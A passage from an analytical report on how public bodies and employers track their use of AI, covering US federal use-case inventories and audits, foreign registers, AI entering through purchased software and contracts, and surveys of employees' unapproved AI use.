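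This is much looser than the EU's test of inference, and a chess program that the European Commission excludes could arguably meet it. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI narrows the definition by leaving out software that only follows rules written by people. It also says no system is too simple to qualify, which would seem to bring in a fitted regression. The reporting instructions required agencies to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but dropped that requirement in 2024.

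The inventory counts use cases, not models or systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sorts them roughly as follows:

| Use | How an agency reports it |
|---|---|
| A model that flags suspicious benefit claims | As a separate entry |
| AI from a contractor, or inside other software | As a separate entry, unless it is one of twenty common uses |
| One of the twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings | Once for the whole agency |
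| Any reportable use that the agency considers high-impact | As a separate entry, with its safeguards if fully deployed |
| Basic or applied research | Usually not at all |
| Intelligence work or a national security system | Not at all |
| Any use in the Department of Defense | Not in this inventory |

The twenty common uses include sorting email, drafting documents, writing code, booking travel and unlocking a phone with face recognition. OMB does not consider it feasible to list every instance of such commercial software. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists eleven of these uses and nothing else. Nine of them rely on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and each has between 1 and 100 users or licences.

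This saves a lot of paperwork, but readers can't tell from a line about staff drafting documents with AI whether they are writing newsletters or letters refusing someone a benefit. The second use gets its own entry only if the agency notices that it might be high-impact. The count also provides little information about the most widely used tools. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

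Despite the research exclusion, an agency must list research if the research is meant to produce an application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving the AI into operations. Agencies can withhold details from the public where the law allows, but not to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. If they are unsure whether to report a use, they should include it.

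### How large the inventory is

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, which means they need minimum risk safeguards, and 215 of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tabulation of OMB's data, counts only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses as deployed, along with 440 pilots, 1,479 still in development or purchase, and 314 retired. The other 338 entries don't seem to fit any of these stages.

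FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth in AI uses reported by federal agencies at nearly 70%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts it at 105%. FedScoop's figure is right, because the 105% is measured from 1,757 uses in 2024, which was almost certainly an early count. When Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, summarized the 2024 inventory in *AI in Action* (2025), 37 agencies had reported just over 1,700 uses. Eight days later, the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* was 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, and the increase from that total is 69%.

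The number of agencies in the 2025 inventory also varies between accounts. Government Executive reports that 56 agencies submitted, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds individual uses from 41. Both counts can be correct if the other 15 agencies reported only common uses, as the Trade Commission did, or no AI at all. The count of 41 is the right one for any comparison based on the 3,611 entries.

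### New uses and newly reported ones

NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much, and that it was now reporting research and development uses it had previously left out. An older audit supports her account. NASA was one of the two agencies with the most reported uses in fiscal year 2022, so it is unlikely to have had almost no AI two years later.

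NASA's 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Without NASA, the total would have grown from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. Part of that growth may also come from better reporting. The Department of Energy's reported uses rose from 79 to 340, and the department had attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to clearer instructions about research.

There is good evidence that some of the growth is real. GAO found that total uses in 11 agencies' inventories nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, accounted for 250 of the 539 additional uses. Much of that technology was new to government offices, so those entries are less likely to be old systems that agencies had only recently identified.

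The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, has both started new uses of AI and added older ones to its lists. It listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS. Staff had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years. But another 43 uses had begun by August 2022 and were added to the IRS's internal inventory only in 2023 or later. If the 10 uses on the 2022 list were all genuine, that list contained at most 10 of 53 uses, or 19%. Some of the 43 may have been exempt, since the IRS made the list for publication and the rules changed afterwards, but the list still left out most of the agency's AI uses.

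### What counts as high-impact

Under OMB's rules, a use of AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. The Biden administration's broader test covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced such outcomes. The share of uses that needed safeguards fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although the number rose from 351 to 445.

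The share differs enormously between agencies:

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this is expected, since Veterans Affairs treats patients and NASA says most of its AI is still in research. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, because the department is responsible for public health and health insurance.

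Other differences clearly come from how officials read the rule. Brookings found that two parts of Homeland Security treated similar uses in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count uses as high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label and noted that the output was not the sole basis. At the Justice Department, one office listed PATTERN as high-impact, and another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has played a part in deciding who qualifies for early release.

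OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one is not. Agencies did this for 110 uses in 2025. If they had kept the label on all of them, the high-impact total would have been a quarter larger. An agency can instead ask its chief AI officer to waive individual safeguards, but it must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a justification. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 agencies' compliance plans in autumn 2025 and found no disclosures of an approved waiver, so agencies seem to have found it easier to decide that a use was not high-impact than to waive its safeguards.

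Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept the label on 175 of those they had previously flagged and removed it from 32, including one that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to handle first. For more than half of the 32, they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also added the label to eight uses that had not had it before. The new wording therefore changed less than the critics might have feared, at least for older uses with the same name in both years.

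Its effect on hiring may be larger. In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that work supplies "the decision's own justification", so the AI is not the principal basis for the decision. OPM insists that this differs from exempting a tool merely because a human oversees it. The distinction matters because agencies are supposed to assess an output whether or not a human is involved.

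That distinction is fair if the official forms an independent judgment, but much weaker if she reads the AI's summaries first. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can greatly affect the outcome and still escape the safeguards. The supermarket chain's CV ranker from the earlier example would be high-risk in Lyon, but a US federal agency could probably use the same program without a high-impact label. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

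### How many entries document safeguards

An agency that has fully deployed a high-impact use must report on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training and a few other safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency said it was still in progress, which is reasonable for a system that already affects people.

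AI Analytics reports that about 71% of high-impact entries are blank for each safeguard. That figure is less useful because it covers all 445 high-impact uses, including pilots and systems in development, for which agencies did not have to answer. On appeals, agencies reported an established way to contest the outcome for 16 uses and one in progress for 78, said appeals did not apply to 34, and left 317 blank.

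An agency that left a field blank may still have put the safeguard in place. Agencies submitted their lists in December 2025 and had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and several revised their entries around that date. But the public record seems to have got worse. Martorana wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the riskier uses by December 2024, whereas the 2025 file records completed assessments for only 37 of 445. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses, had published more about its safeguards the year before. Veterans can't tell whether the department is taking less care or only publishing less about it.

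### What auditors found

GAO's first broad audit of these inventories, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, about 200 of which were in production. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories, often because required fields were empty. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These findings are now dated, and they mostly concern the quality of the entries. The audit did not measure how many uses were missing.

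Inventories can also include entries that are not AI. In early 2024, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses Homeland Security had listed was not AI (Nextgov, *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'*, 2024). Brookings heard that some agencies had listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times.

Later auditors looked harder for omissions. GAO found that the IRS's inventory omitted AI, including biometric technology, that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials responsible did not know that ID.me was using AI. IRS criminal investigators had also omitted several tools that gather online information to build cases. They said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing the tools might reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement.

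GAO and the IRS also disagreed about how to count a model with several uses. The IRS built one model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for enforcement. GAO thought each use should have its own entry, because the uses affect different taxpayers and could carry different risks. The IRS kept a single entry, saying the goal was similar. Neither count is obviously wrong, but a single entry makes it easy to assess the research use and overlook the two enforcement uses.

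An agency can keep a complete internal list of its AI uses and publish only part of it. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and published 49. By June 2025, it had marked 65 of its 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research.

The Department of Agriculture compiles its AI inventory by asking the staff responsible for AI uses to report them once a year. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026) concluded that nobody could verify whether the resulting list of 82 operational uses was complete. The department also keeps a security record of its authorised IT systems, which could have provided a check. But 73 of the 82 uses had started without the required security authorisation and did not appear in that record. The department was also still working on a way to flag AI in the record, so nobody could use it to find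 AI systems missing from the inventory.

MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. In September its inspector general identified a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the list. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers did not consider the pilot high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Listing the pilot would not have been enough to protect borrowers, because its managers would still have put it in the class with lighter requirements.

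### The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and California

The Dutch government has a public register of algorithms, including those that are not AI. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations that counted 433 AI systems, including experiments. Only 5% were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Not every experiment belonged in the register, but a gap this large suggests that largely voluntary registration had captured few of the systems.

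Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are supposed to describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 the website for these descriptions held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found 74 AI uses deployed in 32 of them. Some of the 74 would fall outside the standard because they only help staff with internal work, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

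A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list high-risk automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and that none had declared such a system. Yet the prison service used software to score people's risk of reoffending, and the unemployment office had used fraud scores to pause about 1.1 million claims, of which some 600,000 later proved legitimate. A literal reading of "assist" would probably cover a reoffending score that officials consult. The most likely explanation is that agencies read the definition narrowly, but the department did not check their answers.

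| Register or survey | What it recorded | What another source found |
|---|---|---|
| IRS internal inventory, June 2025 | 126 uses | GAO found missing identity checks and investigation tools |
| Dutch algorithm register, 2024 | 5% of the systems that auditors counted | 433 systems in 70 organisations |
| UK transparency records, January 2025 | 33 records | 74 deployed uses in an earlier survey |
| California's survey, reported in 2025 | No high-risk systems | Scores for reoffending and benefit fraud |

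### Estimating what is missing

As with New York's missing bias audits, an outsider usually can't tell why a use is missing from a public list. The rules may not cover it, the agency may not know about it, or the agency may have withheld it or reported it as a common use. If an agency's list grows from 50 entries to 100, the agency may have doubled its use of AI or found systems it had been running for years. Either way, the new total doesn't show how many systems are still unlisted.

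A second, independent search gives a better idea. Suppose an agency lists 80 uses, and an auditor who searches its contracts without looking at the list finds 50, of which 40 are on it. The list has then caught 80% of what the auditor found. If it catches other uses at the same rate, the agency has about 100:

estimated total = (uses on the list × uses the auditor found) / uses on both = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

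Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method depends on the two searches missing different uses of AI. If the vendor never mentions AI, the manager will leave the software off the list and the contract search will miss it too, so the estimate will be too low. The auditor also has to define a use the same way the agency does, or the two lists will not match even when both are accurate.

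None of the published US audits estimates how complete a whole agency's list is. GAO's reviewers at the IRS followed up particular documents and interviewed the officials responsible, which proved that the list had gaps but could not show how large they were. A wider search looks possible, since an IRS official who had tested keyword searches of contracts thought they were feasible. However, the agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine, and procurement staff warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without naming the technology.

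## How does AI enter through purchased software without review?

Most organisations examine software when they buy it, but they may never examine AI that comes in a routine update, in a purchase too small to need approval, or in the work of a contractor who uses AI. Suppliers often add embedded AI, which is a feature or component of another product, after the buyer has signed the contract. Searching contracts will not find AI added this way.

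### How seven US cities buy AI

The most detailed evidence comes from city governments. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. For a full purchase, a city published its requirements, staff scored the competing proposals, and the city negotiated a contract with the winner. Some cities also required the council to approve the contract or IT staff to review the product first.

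The researchers conclude that cities get most of their AI in other ways. That is plausible, but nobody counted the purchases, and 19 interviews cannot establish a share. The sample also leans towards large cities, because the researchers found participants through personal introductions. The interviewees could hardly have given a reliable count either, since one said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues there said it had. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on software that flags struggling students, describes similar routes into public institutions but bases this on earlier research.

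### Updates to approved software

When a city buys software through the full process, the scoring, IT review and contract negotiation happen before anyone signs. An update triggers none of these steps, because the city is not choosing a vendor or spending new money, and the old contract still applies. The supermarket chain's personnel software, for example, gained a "best match" column this way eight years after the purchase.

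Even a city that notices a new feature may not be able to do much about it. Two of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed said vendors had refused to let their city opt out of new AI features. Six had struggled to disable AI in software their city depended on, such as office programs. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a video-call service is much easier to give up than a payroll system.

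Repeating the usual IT review would not necessarily help. Reviewers typically asked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They did not usually ask whether the software's predictions were valid for the people it would be used on, because ordinary software is supposed to do what its programmers specified.

### Purchases too small to trigger a review

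Cities let employees make small purchases at their own discretion, often with a government payment card. A procurement director told researchers that spending thresholds are a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. This works for office chairs, but price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

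Donated software can bypass the purchasing process. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. The city then doesn't have to run its own tender, but it often accepts the existing terms, so any AI clauses it has written for its own contracts do not apply.

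In all these cases the full review never happened, and nothing prompts one later. A free tool can spread through a whole department without reaching the spending threshold. One of the seven cities closes this gap by sending anything that involves a vendor, including gifts, through a central review.

England's National Health Service (NHS) had a similar problem with ambient voice technology, which records a consultation and turns it into notes. In a June 2025 letter, the NHS's national chief clinical information officer warned that non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The officer told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet national standards, HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’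 AI projects* reports.

The standards required a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before anyone used a tool. SSLMCs, a group of local doctors' committees, adds that tools that summarised consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk class. A hospital or practice would normally check these requirements when commissioning a product. But BusinessCloud, whose article also quotes a supplier, says that doctors often had the unapproved tools on free trials or without formal commissioning. Tech Monitor notes that suppliers had been approaching NHS organisations directly.

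The case shows that tools got around the check, but "widely used" does not measure how often. One of the requirements has since changed. On 29 July 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance under which some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes are not medical devices. A summarising tool that broke the device rule in 2025 may therefore be acceptable now, even if its software has not changed. A practice that skipped the safety and data protection assessments would still have broken the rules.

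### AI that a contractor uses

An agency that buys a service usually specifies the result it wants, such as a report or a verified identity. Officials compare the bidders' prices, qualifications and proposed methods before awarding the contract. If the winner starts using AI a year later, it may still deliver what the contract requires, so officials have no reason to compare bids again. The US tax officials who did not know that their identity-checking contractor used AI were in a similar position.

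Disclosure could fix this, but a general duty to disclose would also cover many trivial uses. A consultant who corrects her grammar with a chatbot would have to report it, just like a contractor whose software determines who fails an identity check.

### The US exemption for common products

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for US federal agencies that buy AI. It excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", a phrase from the underlying statute. To apply the exclusion, an agency asks two questions:

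1. Is the product widely available to the public, and not specialised or customised for agencies?
2. Does it have substantial purposes other than AI?

If both answers are yes, the product is probably exempt. OMB gives the example of an ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably not be exempt.

This saves agencies from reviewing every spellchecker, but neither question is about what the AI does to people. Suppose a federal agency used the supermarket chain's personnel software. The product is on general sale and mostly handles payroll and leave, so it would probably remain exempt after the vendor added a column that ranks job applicants. The government has separate rules for using AI, which might still apply, but somebody would have to notice the column first. (The inventory has its own shortcut for twenty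 common uses, which does not settle whether a purchase is exempt.)

OMB also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, meaning at the contractor's own choice rather than because the contract requires it. Agencies must consider whether a particular contract should require the contractor to disclose such use, but they do not have to require disclosure.

### A disclosure duty that did not survive

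The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government buy from, tried to go further in 2026. Its March draft of a new contract clause would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* confirms that the draft covered both AI supplied to the government and AI that contractors used in their own work. However, the draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of an AI system from the same statute as OMB's memo, so it may have left out common products too.

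After industry objected, GSA narrowed the clause in June to large language models that process government data. The June version also exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

The final clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA changed both exemptions again. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that for the clause to apply, the language model must be "a material feature" of the product and must handle government data.

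The table applies OMB's memo and GSA's final clause to five purchases under a GSA contract.

| What the agency receives | OMB's purchasing memo | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built for the agency | Applies | Applies |
| A common word processor that corrects spelling without a language model | Probably exempt | Does not apply |
| The same word processor, with a language model that drafts letters from agency files | Probably exempt | Probably applies |
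| Common personnel software that ranks applicants without a language model | Probably exempt | Does not apply |
| A report by a consultant who chose to use a chatbot | Exempt | Usually does not apply |

The applicant-ranking software escapes both, although it probably matters more to the people it affects than the word processor does. GSA's clause is mainly about protecting government data, which helps explain the omission.

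The clause should help with informal purchases under GSA contracts, because it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. The cities that bought AI below their spending thresholds had to accept the vendor's terms unchanged.

### How the English health service treats updates

England's approach to ambient voice tools depends on what a product does, not on how common it is. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell hospital boards to have a process for reviewing any change in functionality that could alter a product's regulatory status. The boards' contracts should also give them rights to audit compliance and manage such changes, "including at AI model update milestones".

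If an update allows a note-taking tool to suggest diagnoses, the tool becomes a medical device, and the hospital is supposed to check whether it has the right certification, even if the hospital has bought nothing new. M-25-22 has no comparable instruction for an American agency to check an exempt office product when an update changes what it does.

The English approach still depends on the hospital noticing the change. A public registry of suppliers helps buyers find products, but the law firm Bird & Bird describes it as self-certification. A listing therefore does not replace the hospital's own checks.

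### Notices and component lists

If vendors had to notify buyers of new features, buyers would have an occasion to review an update. Voluntary notice seems unreliable, since Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors that did not provide even basic information about their AI until the city asked.

Under GSA's clause, contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model's output worse. A new feature that works as intended may do none of these things. If a supplier adds a feature to an existing product that summarizes benefit applications well, the agency may get no notice under this provision, even though the product now has a new role in decisions. The clause has applied for less than two months, so there is no evidence yet of what suppliers report or how agencies use the reports.

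A notice is also of limited use to a buyer that cannot test the change. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy another part of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. The supplier may then have to keep two versions running for a while, and the buyer needs staff who can design a test. Zava acknowledges that a small company would also lack GSA's bargaining power.

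Nobody has published a good estimate of what these duties cost. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, asked GSA to reduce the compliance burden of the June draft and phase in its requirements, though its members would benefit from lighter rules. GSA's final clause does cap the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value if the government ends the order because of the contractor's failure. On a $400,000 order, the cap would be $100,000.

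A component list would tell the buyer which models and data a product contains. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public bodies, makes a similar request when it asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how vendors respond, based on 39 completed sheets scored from 1 to 3 and interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

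Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance metric without giving a number.

Some vendors were unwilling to say more because competitors could obtain the answers through public records requests. Others did not know the answers. A company that builds a product on another developer's model often cannot find out how that developer trained it, and a legal duty to list components would not change that. PSC raised a related objection to GSA's draft, calling it unworkable to pass contract duties down to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract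 with the company that uses its model.

A shorter list might work better. Several people whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested standard options for commonly used models, so that a vendor could select the one inside its product. This would take little effort, and the buyer would learn that the product contains AI and whose model it uses, which is enough to put it on an inventory. The buyer would not learn whether the product works well, and the vendor would have to correct the list whenever it changed the model. Vendors might also give fuller answers if the lists were mandatory or confidential, since these sheets were voluntary and mostly public.

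More detail does not always help buyers. In the city study, a privacy specialist described asking vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but not knowing whether the answer was good.

### Default settings and renewal dates

If suppliers' updates delivered new AI features switched off, someone at the buying organisation would have to turn them on, and the organisation could require a review first. City employees' difficulties with opting out suggest that a working switch would be valuable, but neither study tested whether it leads to more reviews. A switch probably would not do so if any employee could turn the feature on.

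Suppliers would have to build the switch, which may be hard for features deep inside a product. They would also lose some users who never look for the feature. Buyers would have to decide about each feature, including many harmless ones. The switch would not remove any of the supplier's duties under the EU AI Act.

Of these remedies, review at renewal probably takes buyers the least extra work, because their staff have to look at the contract anyway. Federal agencies already have a version of it. M-25-22 covers an older AI contract if the agency exercises an option to extend it and does so more than 180 days after 3 April 2025. The exemption for common products still applies at renewal.

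The main drawback of reviewing software at renewal is delay. If a feature is equally likely to arrive at any point in a three-year contract, it will run for 18 months on average before the review. Free tools and gifts may have no renewal date. But a buyer has more leverage just before renewing than in the middle of a contract, if it could realistically switch products.

Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had separated AI review from purchasing, so even an employee who wanted a free or cheap tool might have to request a review. In one city that required review, an IT director turned down a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers often lacked the authority to stop a purchase, and the cities went ahead with many products whose vendors had not met their standards.

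## How much AI do employees use without approval?

Opening a free chatbot account doesn't trigger a purchasing review, because the employee signs no contract and spends no money. If a recruiter at the supermarket chain pastes 200 CVs into her private account and asks for the ten best, the chain has an applicant-ranking tool that isn't listed in any contract or inventory, which is an example of shadow AI. The chain may well be a deployer under the EU AI Act without knowing it, although if it had forbidden the chatbot, it could argue that the recruiter did not act under its authority.

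Surveys of shadow AI mix at least four situations:

- A banned tool: the chain has blocked public chatbots, and the recruiter uses one on her phone.
- A tool that nobody has assessed: the chain has no rule about chatbots because nobody there has considered them.
- An approved tool used for an unapproved task: the chain pays for an assistant to draft emails, and the recruiter ranks applicants with it.
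- Use hidden from a manager: the recruiter presents the assistant's shortlist as her own work.

Hidden use and unapproved use can overlap, but an employee can also hide her use of an approved tool or use a banned one with her manager's knowledge. For rules that depend on what AI does to people, the use of AI for unapproved tasks matters most, but most surveys cover only tools.

Journalists also confuse approved and unapproved use. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) uses the example of the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who used ChatGPT for work although the agency blocks it. But CISA said the director had a temporary exception, and if so, the use was approved.

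### Why the vendors' surveys disagree

Companies that sell technology or write about it sponsor most of the surveys. 1Password (2025) surveyed 5,200 desk-based workers in six countries, and Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls* reports the overall result. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* covers a survey by Cybernews, HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by Lenovo, and Williams's (2026) *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* covers one by BlackFog.

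| Sponsor and its business | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, password and access software | 2025 | 5,200 desk-based workers in six countries | 27% have used AI tools their company had not approved |
| Cybernews, security news and product reviews | 2025 | Just over 1,000 US employees | 59% use AI tools without formal approval |
| Lenovo, computers and IT services | December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff of large organisations in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside IT oversight |
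| BlackFog, software against data theft | Published January 2026 | 2,000 staff of companies with over 500 employees, UK and US | 49% use AI tools their employer has not approved |

The differences between surveys are too large to be chance. In 2025, 1Password's figure for the United States alone was 25%, and the Cybernews survey's was 59%. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure, so the gap must come mostly from who answered and how the sponsors worded their questions.

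Lenovo and BlackFog are measuring different things, because a tool can be outside the IT department's oversight and still have a department head's approval. Some headline figures also leave out people who don't use AI. A well-known 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), found that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work. AI users were 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed, so this is about 59% of knowledge workers. Bringing a tool to work also doesn't mean that the employer objects to it.

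Averaging the four results in the table doesn't give a useful overall figure, because the average wouldn't describe any actual group of workers. The simple average is about 40%, using the middle of Lenovo's range, and the average weighted by sample size is about 32%.

Most of these sponsors sell products that employers are more likely to buy if shadow AI worries them. The sponsor also chooses the questions and decides which number to put first in the press release, though the answers may still be true. Commercial interest can't fully explain the results, since 1Password has a similar incentive and reported much less shadow AI than BlackFog.

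The more recent surveys have the same problem. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that two-thirds of workers use unapproved tools. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, also by Hale, reported that half of workers do so every month, based on a survey involving the office equipment maker Ricoh. The lower October figure doesn't show that use fell.

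### Better surveys

The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) ran a much larger study, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*. KPMG sells advice on AI, but academics led the research. They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The findings about work come from the more than 32,000 respondents who had jobs (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

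Of the employees who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, including 13% who did so only rarely. Since 27% of employees never use AI at work, the 44% comes to about 32% of all employees, assuming the researchers asked everyone who used AI at all.

This figure is close to 1Password's and within Lenovo's range, but partly by coincidence, because someone can also break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it customer data. A third of AI users whose employer had no policy on generative AI also said they had broken the rules, presumably meaning other rules, such as confidentiality. In answer to separate questions about other kinds of shadow AI, 56% of users said they had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 57% said they had hidden their use or passed off AI output as their own.

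Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) used a better sample but asked a narrower question in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. They drew 98,049 German employees at random within groups defined by skill, age and size of firm, interviewed 9,835 of them in the second half of 2024, and weighted the answers to match the workforce. Because only one in ten took part, people interested in technology may still be overrepresented. They found that 64% of employees used AI, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced their main tool.

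That leaves roughly 43% of German employees relying mainly on AI that their employer did not introduce. The share who use AI without approval may be lower or higher, because an employer may be happy with a translation website it never introduced, and someone whose main tool is official may also use an unofficial one. About a quarter of informal users worked with AI often or always, compared with nearly half of those whose employer had supplied the tool.

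German employers report less unapproved AI use. Bitkom, a trade association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees. Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025) reports that private AI tools were in widespread use at 8% of the companies and in isolated use at 17%, while another 17% suspected they were being used. heise's *Shadow AI in companies is increasing significantly* adds that 23% had rules for using AI, up from 15% a year earlier. These are percentages of companies, so subtracting them from the employees' figures would not show how much use employers miss.

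A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to a third of employees had, by early 2025, used AI at work at least once without approval or against the rules. The share is probably higher now because more people use AI, but the evidence for that comes mainly from sponsored surveys.

### Doctors and civil servants

Studies of single professions show which of the four situations is common. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,005 UK family doctors from January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier, and most of those users chose ChatGPT. Only 3% of all respondents said their employer had prohibited such tools, while 85% said it had not encouraged them. Most of this use therefore probably involved tools that nobody had assessed. The word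 "employer" doesn't fit many of the respondents well, because 44% were partners or principals, who help run the practice.

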